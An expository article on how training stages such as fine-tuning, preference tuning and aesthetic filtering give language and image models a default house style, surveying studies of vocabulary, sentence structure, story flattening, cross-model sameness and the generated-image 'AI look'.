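# Default aesthetic preferences of generative models and the narrowing of style

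## How a generative model acquires a default style

A generative model is a program trained on very large collections of text or images to produce new ones on request. Requests rarely specify everything about the result. When a user doesn't ask for a style, the output still has one, and this is the model's aesthetic default. Language and image models trained on people's preferences tend to fall back on the same habits across requests. If those habits are regular enough for people to recognise or measure, the model has a house style.

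*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, InstructGPT, includes a sample request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The request roughly fixes the plot and length, but leaves open whether the bear has a name, who narrates, how long the sentences run, whether the story is funny or solemn and whether it ends on a moral. None of these choices has a neutral option, since short, plain sentences are as much a style as ornate ones. A request for "a portrait of an old woman" leaves just as much open, including whether the result should look like a photograph or a painting. Training mostly determines whatever the request doesn't specify.

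### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model. Developers adjust a language model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in text collected largely from the web. Image models are trained on captioned pictures, and most current designs learn to recover a picture from noise using its caption as a guide.

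A base model continues documents and has no fixed manner of answering, so its style depends on what the prompt resembles. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might. Some styles are still more likely than others, because common kinds of writing and picture take up more of the training data than rare ones. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on an image model, describes raw web data in which frequent concepts dominate and the model gets little exposure to rare ones.

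The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the same next-token training on requests paired with good answers. The model learns the question-and-answer format from these examples, along with whatever style the answers share. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, used about a million examples at this stage, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o. A style can therefore pass from one developer's model to another's before raters compare any answers.

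### Comparisons, and the score built from them

Preference tuning then pushes a model towards outputs that raters prefer. A rater may be a person or a model standing in for one. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The rankings record only the order of the answers, not whether a contractor put one first because it was accurate, sounded friendly or was nicely laid out.

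To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note, comes from the matching of players in games. It gives the probability that a rater prefers one output to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

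- $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs for it.
- $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$.
- $r(x,y)$ is a score: one number for how good output $y$ is as a response to $x$.
- $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718; raising it to the power of the score makes every quantity in the fraction positive.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

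Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Because the scores aren't known in advance, developers train a reward model to estimate them. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the output the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The loss falls as the chosen output's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The trained model can score any output, including ones that no person has read, and its single score stands for the judgments of all the raters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading too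 much into that score, because the formula is used for the simple loss it gives and leaves out much of what makes preferences vary. The InstructGPT figures suggest that reward models are imprecise. Models trained on some of the contractors' choices predicted those of the others correctly 69.6% of the time, though the contractors themselves agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

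### Optimising against the score

In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Pushed too far, this finds outputs that score well and read badly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

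$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to possible outputs, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the set it gave before this step. The first term is the average score. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. In the best solution, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

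Suppose that, before this step, the model writes the bear story plainly half the time and ornately the other half, and that raters, all else being equal, pick the ornate version in 60 comparisons out of 100. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap in scores is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If $\beta$ is 1, the tuned model writes ornately 60% of the time, matching the raters. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1 and the model writes ornately 98% of the time, even though raters picked the plain version in 40 comparisons out of 100. Real training stops short of the exact solution and real scores are noisy, so the actual figures would likely differ. But in general, when the penalty is weak, a mild preference among raters becomes a near-constant habit of the model.

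Ouyang and colleagues describe one such habit in their own model. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that contractors may have favoured hedged answers because their written instructions told them to reward humility about what one knows, and that the reward model then learned this preference. The paper does not test this conjecture, but each step is an ordinary part of the procedure. Other habits have less obvious origins. When a user asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3, the base model, replied with three more story requests. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT wrote the story and put its lost, exhausted frog under a starry sky in sweet, bewitching air, details the user had not requested.

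Comparing a model just before and just after preference tuning shows most directly what the tuning adds. Lambert prints answers from two such versions of Tülu 3 to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version with only supervised fine-tuning writes four paragraphs of continuous prose. The preference-tuned version gives similar information at greater length, in numbered points with bold labels followed by lists of applications and challenges, even though its developers had used a method that controls for length. One pair is weak evidence, but Lambert sees the same drift across the field. He attributes it to the raters, because long answers can seem thorough to someone judging quickly, and training aims at the average preference of many such people. He also gives a counterexample. Llama 3's chat models did very well on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous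 answers, and the accepted explanation is that they were more succinct and clever than their rivals. Preference tuning can therefore produce different styles, depending on which answers are compared and who compares them.

Training recipes have expanded since 2022. Direct preference optimisation, the method behind the tuned Tülu answer, trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers have also added reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and for several recent models they merged specialised versions into one at the end. Lambert still attributes style mainly to the preference stage.

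### Filtering the pictures a model sees

Image models go through similar stages, but aesthetic preferences often shape them earlier, when developers select pictures for pretraining. The developers predict how appealing people would find each picture and discard those below a cut-off.

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, described an influential aesthetic filter built for LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets. People had scored pictures from 1 to 10 for how much they liked them. A small model learned to predict those scores from a numerical summary of each picture, and then rated 2.37 billion pictures with English captions. A cut-off of 5 kept 600 million pictures, about a quarter. A cut-off of 6 kept 12 million, and 6.5 kept 625,000, about one in 3,800. The team behind Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image models, trained version 1 on the pictures that scored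 5 or more. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) later audited whose taste the predictor reflects.

Filtering training pictures by aesthetic score is still common. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, also drops everything that scores below 5. That rule and a minimum image size reduced about 2.8 billion pictures from two web collections to 91 million. Some developers tighten the filter as training goes on, so the last pictures a model trains on are the ones with the highest aesthetic scores. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises its threshold from 3.0 to 4.6 and later adds a second aesthetic scorer with its own cut-offs, and *Mage-Flow* (2026) also applies stricter aesthetic standards in its later stages.

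*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) scores pictures without ratings, using a general vision-language model to measure how closely each one matches phrases such as "an aesthetically pleasing image with good lighting". The standard of beauty here presumably comes from how people have used such words in captions.

Pictures that pass this kind of filter share a recognisable style. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorted 39 million pictures into ten bands by aesthetic score. The low bands held drab pictures crowded with text, while the higher bands held professional-looking photographs and paintings. Its selection favoured pictures with a clear main subject, pleasing colours and an artistic touch. The filter tends to remove pictures like a drab, cluttered snapshot of a kitchen, even though a user may want one.

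Aesthetic scorers also disagree with one another. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares several on the same varied set of images. LAION's scorer gave very high marks to anime and casual snapshots, while the ERNIE-Image developers' own scorer preferred professional photography, polished anime and film-like images, and marked down low-quality snapshots. The report presents this as correcting a bias, which is true for a developer who wants film-like images, but it also replaces one taste with another, as any choice of scorer does.

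Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, object to selecting training pictures by quality score because a scorer may mark down a deliberately blurred photograph. They use such scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, never to show the model more of the high-scoring ones. Krea markets its model on stylistic range, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the point about blur is still valid. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes filtering for appeal while aiming to keep realistic, artistic and design-oriented styles in the training data. That seems feasible if the cut-off is low or varies by type of picture, but much harder with one strict cut-off for all pictures.

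### Style, variety and quality

Having a recognisable style, lacking variety and being bad are separate properties of machine-made work, though complaints often treat them as one. A newspaper with a strict house style may still print thousands of otherwise varied articles, many of them excellent. A model that returned the same charming bear story a hundred times would have very low variety, but a reader who saw only one copy would have no complaint. A model that draws hands badly in a hundred different visual styles produces varied work of poor quality.

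When Krea's developers rewarded their image model only for general appeal and for following the prompt, it could learn to produce pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or garbled lettering. They had to train a separate reward model to catch these faults. Krea 2 also includes a language model that expands short requests into detailed descriptions, and Lee and colleagues report that such a component can learn a single safe style that scores well. The developers therefore added a reward for visual differences among images made from the same request. When they set its weight too low, the outputs quickly became less varied, so they kept the reward on throughout training.

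The boundary between style and quality is the least clear of these. Anyone can count fingers or check a spelling, but whether soft focus is a fault depends on what the picture is for, and a numbered list can help one reader and irritate another who wanted an essay. Lambert goes further and argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, so presenting an answer better improves the answer. If he is right, developers cannot remove a model's aesthetic preferences without affecting quality, and which output is better will always depend on who is judging.

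Three questions remain. What is the default style in prose and in pictures? Does it reflect the taste of the many people who use these models, or of the few who wrote the examples, ranked the answers and set the cut-offs? Should a model have an aesthetic default at all, or should each user's taste settle the style?

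## What counts as a house style in machine-written prose

A habit in a model's prose belongs to its house style if it recurs across unrelated prompts, differs from what people write in comparable circumstances, and appears without the user asking for it. Putting a lighthouse in every story about the sea may not meet the first condition, since the habit could be limited to that subject. A cover letter that opens stiffly, with enthusiasm for the role, doesn't meet the second, because people's cover letters often open the same way. Bullet points don't meet the third if the user asked for them.

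The comparison with human writing is the hardest to get right. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of editing machine drafts towards a personal style, follows the linguists Biber and Conrad in treating style as patterns of vocabulary and grammar, separate from register, which depends on the situation, and genre, which depends on the kind of text. Medical abstracts are full of long nouns whoever writes them, so a model's abstracts should be compared with human abstracts, not with a general sample of the web.

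These conditions don't establish where a habit came from. To find out, researchers compare a base model with the tuned model made from it. Such a comparison usually measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, because only a few developers release the versions in between. In this section, a "tuned" model is one that has had any training after pretraining.

### Vocabulary

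Studies of scientific English have reported sharp rises since 2022 in the use of words such as "intricate", "nuanced" and "underscore". Much of that work started from lists of suspect words that researchers picked by hand. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, replaced the lists with an automatic measure, the Triangulated Preference Shift score, which compares human text, a base model and a tuned model.

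They sampled 42,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, published between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They cut each abstract in half and had models continue the first half, using a base model and its tuned counterpart from each of six families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi). Each prompt therefore had three continuations, the original human one, one from a base model and one from its tuned counterpart, which allowed a close comparison with human prose.

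For each word, they then took four short windows from every continuation, typically 50 tokens long, and calculated how often a window contained the word in any of its inflected forms. Because this counts presence and ignores repetition, a few documents that use a word over and over can't distort the result. The score for a word is

$$\mathrm{TPS} = \min\{\,l_I - l_H,\; l_I - l_B\,\} - \max\{\,0,\; l_B - l_H\,\}$$

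- $l_H$ is the share of windows with the word in the human text.
- $l_B$ is the share in the base model's text.
- $l_I$ is the share in the tuned model's text.

Suppose a word appears in 2% of the human windows, 2% of the base model's and 8% of the tuned model's. Both gaps are 6 points and the base model has no excess to subtract, so the score is 6. If the base model's share is 3%, the smaller gap is 5 points and the excess is 1, so the score falls to 4. If the base model's share is 7%, the smaller gap is 1 point and the excess is 5, so the score is −4, even though the tuned model still uses the word four times as often as people do. The score is a cautious measure of what tuning contributes because, where the base model already overuses a word, it is positive only if tuning adds more than the base model's own excess.

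The highest-scoring items across the six families include "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight", "potential" and "crucial", but also "to", "this", "these" and the comma. The everyday words rank high partly because the score is a difference in percentage points. A word that rises from 0.01% of windows to 0.1% becomes ten times as common but gains less than a tenth of a point, while "this" could gain several points from a modest proportional rise. "Delve", the best-known example of machine vocabulary, is not in the top 20, but 22 of the top 30 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs had appeared in earlier research on machine-written text.

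Ming and colleagues also combined the word scores into one figure for each model's whole output. The tuned model's figure was higher than the base model's in all six families, including by 73% for Falcon, 42% for OLMo, 41% for Gemma and 19% for Llama. Tuning generally moved vocabulary towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance". Ming and colleagues tentatively read this as a shift towards prestigious language, though Llama's overall share of such words fell. A companion paper, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026), adds a separate score for overuse alone and reports that the results hold up on further data.

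This is strong evidence that tuning changes word choice, but it covers only one genre, so it can't show that the same words are overused in letters or stories. It also can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge.

### Grammar

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) studied sentence structure in news writing. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. The older models were base models released before October 2023 (four sizes of LLaMA, plus Falcon and Mistral), and the newer ones were tuned models (three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o). They compared the models' paragraphs with the real opening paragraphs from each period.

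A hand-built computer grammar of English then labelled every construction in these texts. To measure variety, Gude and colleagues used the Shannon index, which ecologists apply to species:

$$H' = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all constructions that belong to type $i$. A writer who used two constructions equally often would score 0.69, and one who used them in a 90/10 split would score 0.33.

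The journalists scored highest on constructions in both periods, and their scores barely changed. The newer models scored lower than the older ones. On the grammar's word types, which group words by how they behave in a sentence, the older models were more varied than the journalists, and the newer models were much less varied than the older ones.

The change is clearest in sentence length. About 32% of the journalists' sentences in 2025 had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% of the older models' sentences and 1% to 4% of the newer models'. The newer models' sentences were longer than people's but easier for the grammar to parse. These models favoured modified nouns and trailing participles, as in "facing dim prospects of passing a funding measure", and used fewer proper names, measurements and reporting verbs such as "said".

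Some of this may come from the set-up. The base models continued the text, while the tuned models were told to write as a professional journalist in a paragraph of two or three sentences, which discourages fragments. The two groups also differ in age, size and training data. Mistral comes closest to a matched pair, and its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%, but its version and prompt also changed.

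The missing names and quotations probably have another cause as well. A model given only a headline has no information about who said what. A base model makes up a senator and a quotation, but Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models leave out specifics because developers have trained them not to state falsehoods. If so, part of the bland news style is a side effect of training for accuracy and not evidence that anyone preferred it.

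*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, measuring how much each model's reply reused the sentence structures of the message before it. The tuned model reused more in every pair. But the tuned models' replies also overlapped more with unrelated messages, and the difference between tuned and base models reversed once the analysis held the structure of the reply constant. One explanation is that tuned models rely on common constructions, which overlap with almost any message. That would be a house style in the sense used here, because the constructions recur whatever the prompt.

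*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), which barred models from using particular tokens, indirectly supports this. Under the restriction, the tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral did between 17.4% and 48.1% worse, while their base versions ranged from 7.1% better to 11.2% worse. According to the paper, tuning teaches models a small set of answer templates, and models that can't use those templates have no alternative, so they give minimal replies.

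### Narrative

The best evidence on the effects of each training stage comes from a study of fiction. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage. These were the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after direct preference optimisation, and the final model, after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

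Each version continued human-written stories from four points between 40% and 90% of the way through, and the rest of the original story served as the comparison. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), a set of writing workshops (230) and StoryStar, a free self-publishing site (100).

To measure how a story moves between topics, Li and colleagues turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. A story scores high if it lingers on one subject and then leaps to another, and low if each sentence moves on by the same amount. To measure style, they used a different embedding, designed to ignore content, and calculated how far a model's continuations were from the human ones and how much they varied from story to story.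 The results for the *New Yorker* stories follow.

| Measure | Human | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style (0 = same distribution) | reference | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

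The base model doesn't write like a person either. Its style varied six times as much as the human authors', and 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, against 20% of theirs. Tuning overcorrected, reducing conflict to about 7.5% of sentences in the final model's continuations and raising emotionally neutral sentences to about 45%, against 29% in the human text.

The final model also wrote in much the same way whichever source it was continuing. On the scale used for distance from human style, the largest gap between the three human collections was 0.61, while the largest gap between the model's continuations of them was 0.01. Since each story's opening sets a tone for the model to follow, this is good evidence of a style that recurs across prompts, at least within English short fiction.

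Any single model might look uniform beside hundreds of authors, so Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each version of the model wrote from the same opening. Variation among these fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning, and to between 37% and 43% in the two later versions.

They also considered whether flattening is simply good editing. That explanation has some appeal because the base model's prose is so overwrought, but the tuned models moved furthest from *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited of the three collections. The study included no readers, so it doesn't show whether anyone finds the flatter stories worse.

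### Sameness across models

A house style might belong to one developer or to the whole industry. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that models from different developers converge. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for testing. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request.

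Answers were compared by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two versions of Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page.

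Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a suitable baseline. The original comparison was with answers to different requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, and almost any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison implied. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

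The dispute extends to the paper's most famous example, in which models wrote metaphors about time and the answers appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, a pattern of one dominant idea with a long tail of others. The river metaphor is also an ancient human one, and neither paper has a set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written.

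*Artificial Hivemind* also compares answers to different requests. Their average similarity was 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did, so this kind of embedding evidently captures little of a model's manner once the topic changes. The paper is therefore evidence that models give similar answers to the same request, but it offers little evidence about whether they carry a style from one request to the next.

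Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of models' answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models, and language models acting as judges, matched the human ratings less well on answers that divided the annotators, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. This is roughly what one would expect when a single score stands for all the raters. Style is a likely source of such disagreements, so reward models are probably less reliable at judging it. These findings don't show that reward models caused the sameness. Testing that would require changing the reward model and retraining the language model.

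In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asks models for one-word answers, which avoids the need for embeddings. The current version covers 105 models, up from 44 in the first versions, and each model answered 96 prompts eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree." In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

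For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with people, using surveys that recorded the first example each person gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people said "oak" first. The procedures differ, since people were listing as many examples as they could, and the respondents were American undergraduates from around 2004. Even so, the gap is wide, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories.

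The census clearly shows that models from more than twenty developers share defaults on questions where any answer would do, including some defaults that people don't share. One-word answers have no sentence rhythm or tone, though, and Parikh says the census doesn't measure style.

### A study that finds no effect of tuning

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion about tuning. Mahapatra counted 24 features that a simple text search can find, including headers, bullet points, semicolons, "delve into" and "in conclusion". Each of 13 models wrote 1,000 texts, and Mahapatra divided each feature's frequency in those texts by its frequency in a large sample of training data. A ratio of 1 means the feature is as common in the model's writing as in the training data.

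Most features were much more or much less frequent in the models' output than in the training data. On average, headers were about 169 times as frequent, and "in conclusion" about 50 times. Em dashes, which many people take as a sign of machine writing, were only 18% as frequent. But in four pairs of base and tuned models, there was no statistically significant difference in the average ratio of output frequency to training-data frequency.

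| Pair | Base model's average ratio | Tuned model's average ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes that tuning doesn't cause the machine voice. In Mahapatra's account, people mostly ask models for formal explanations, which contain many headers and lists, and a model that has started a list tends to continue it.

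The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, in one of them thirteenfold. A test that can't distinguish a thirteenfold rise from chance is probably too weak to detect much, so its failure to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. One pair also isn't quite matched, since it compares version 0.3 of Mistral's base model with version 0.2 of its tuned model.

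Ratios make the problem worse, because rare features dominate the average. In OLMo's tuned model, headers were about 2,100 times as frequent as in the training data, and that one feature accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average. The ratio is so high because headers almost never occur in the sample of Dolma that Mahapatra used as OLMo's baseline. They are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the dataset used for most of the other models, so the same output would have a ratio of roughly 2.6 against the Pile. The Triangulated Preference Shift score has the reverse bias, giving common words much more weight than rare ones, so the two studies can disagree even if both counted correctly.

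They also use different human text. All 15 of Mahapatra's prompts ask for exposition, such as an analysis of remote work, while the training data mixes many kinds of document. Much of the measured gap is therefore between essays and other kinds of writing, which affects base and tuned models alike and can hide a difference between them. Biber and Conrad's distinction between genre and style helps avoid this confusion. Mahapatra's explanation still has some merit, because some of what readers call the machine voice may be ordinary expository prose, which chatbots produce in enormous quantities because people ask for it.

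Finally, an average frequency does not measure variety. A model that puts one header in every text and a model that puts ten headers in every tenth text get the same ratio, but only the first has a uniform style. The story study and the news study measured variety and found their largest changes there.

Three of the studies tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the apparent effect of tuning on style depended on what each study measured. On Mahapatra's features, the tuned version was slightly closer to the training data than the base version was. Ming and colleagues found a moderate shift in the vocabulary of medical abstracts. When Li and colleagues had both versions continue *New Yorker* stories, the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 68.4% in the base version to 35.3% in the tuned version.

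### What preference tuning adds

Training after pretraining changes how models write. Matched pairs of models show changes in vocabulary across six families and in fiction across OLMo and three other families. One study with four pairs and a noisy measure is not enough to overturn that evidence. How much of the change comes from preference tuning is much less certain, because only studies that test each training stage can isolate its effect.

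In the story study, supervised fine-tuning coincided with a change from raw text to a chat format, so either could have caused the differences from the base model. The format stayed the same during the next stage, direct preference optimisation, when variation in style across stories fell from 0.84 to 0.49 of the human level and topic jumps became more even. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. The changes during direct preference optimisation are the clearest evidence that preference tuning itself narrows style, though they come from one family of models.

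The choice of answer follows a different pattern. Parikh measured how surprising the answers from each training stage of several open models were, given the answers of the 105 models. The scores are in bits, and each extra bit means an answer is half as likely. OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 5.88 bits as a base model to 2.18 after preference optimisation, with most of the drop coming from supervised fine-tuning, which brought it to 2.44. For Tülu 3, preference optimisation moved the answers slightly away from the consensus. Even "serendipity" fits this pattern. OLMo's base model never chose it in 199 valid answers, supervised fine-tuning raised it to 14%, and preference optimisation cut it to 7%.

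Part of that first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh read the probabilities directly, the base models already ranked the consensus answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories. So many of these preferences come from pretraining, and fine-tuning can turn a preference into a fixed answer or create a new preference. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models choosing a number from 1 to 30, and in every pair the tuned model spread its choices less evenly. One base model's most likely number was 17, at 17.8%, while its tuned version gave 15 with a probability of 99.3%.

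Together, these results suggest that supervised fine-tuning has the most influence on which answer a model gives, and that preference tuning then reduces the variety in how it writes. This reading is tentative because it rests on a few open models and two very different measures. It also does not explain what in the preference data narrows the style. Raters may have liked conventional prose, or the answers they compared may already have been conventional. Li and colleagues note that separating such causes would require changing the training data and repeating the training.

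Some of the sameness comes from reasoning before answering rather than from tuning. For 25 models whose reasoning mode users can switch off, Parikh found that answers were more conventional with the usual settings, averaging 1.54 bits, than with reasoning off, averaging 2.10 bits.

Tuning doesn't have to lead to uniform answers either. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Parikh attributes the difference to training after the base model, which for V3.2 included further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe.

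## The default look of generated images and web pages

People who use image models often complain of an "AI look". They usually describe waxy skin without pores, a blurred background, bright saturated colour and a single centred subject. Developers recognise it too. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of a model built to avoid the look, calls it oversaturated, and Lee and colleagues write that many image systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. Both companies were promoting an alternative, so their descriptions need checking.

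As with prose, a feature of generated pictures counts as house style if it recurs across prompts, differs from comparable human work, and appears without the user asking for it.

### Testing the AI look

A blurred background is better evidence of a model's default style in a picture of a cluttered kitchen, where few photographers would use one, than in a portrait. Portrait photographers blur backgrounds on purpose, so a generated portrait with a soft background looks much like a human one. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that 50,444 participants were worse at telling photographs from AI-generated images in portraits than in complex scenes such as candid groups. The paper suggests that one person against a blurred background offers fewer clues.

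The same study found that generated pictures the researchers had selected by hand were harder to identify as AI-generated than 84% of the unselected ones from the same prompts. Pictures posted online have probably been selected too, which affects anyone who judges the AI look from them. The study also catalogues visible errors, and a malformed hand makes a picture recognisable whatever its style.

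The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, gives a broader comparison with human pictures. A neural network extracts visual features from two collections of images, and the FID measures how far apart the collections are in the average and spread of those features. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) compared generated images with MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. All four preference-tuning methods moved the model's images further from the photographs, raising the FID from 13.05 to between 16.39 and 18.28. But the tuning used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of requests to an image model, which, according to the paper, call for different pictures from those in MS-COCO. Some of the increase may come from that mismatch.

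*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gave Midjourney, a commercial image generator, ambiguous or unrecognisable prompts and found that it produced the same pictures repeatedly. One of them, a woman with a bird in place of a hat, appeared with only minor variations in response to quite different prompts. Adding style words changed the picture's appearance but kept the motif, so the subject recurred more persistently than the style.

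*ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image models depict abstract ideas, found a similar pattern on a small scale. In three attempts at each idea, GPT-Image-2 repeatedly used wedding rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom". Many illustrators would also draw rings for marriage. Other models drew the ideas differently, and the paper says that not every concept follows this pattern.

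Prompts that describe the subject in detail and leave the treatment open would isolate style better. With a vague prompt, the model determines both subject and treatment, so it is hard to tell whether two pictures look alike because of their lighting or because each contains a bird.

### A loop between an image model and a captioner

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on sameness in generated images. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a prompt, LLaVA described the image in words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this cycle 100 times without human involvement.

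Hintze and colleagues wanted the starting prompts to be as varied as possible. A language model wrote one-sentence scenes of up to 30 words from random word lists, and a search program replaced the least distinctive scenes with more unusual ones over 2,000 rounds. The final 100 prompts included eight weary travellers setting out at sunrise on a plan that seems impossible, and someone alone in nature finding an eight-page book in a forgotten language. The researchers ran each prompt at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how random LLaVA's word choices are, for a total of 700 runs.

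One run began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. The pictures went from a politician in front of a newspaper to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all runs, the captions soon moved far from the original prompts, and the amount of change per step settled after about 20 cycles.

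To count the endpoints, Hintze and colleagues sorted the final captions into groups by their embeddings and arrived at 12:

- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- city streets at night
- gothic cathedral interiors
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- domestic scenes and food
- ornate palace interiors
- villages and countryside
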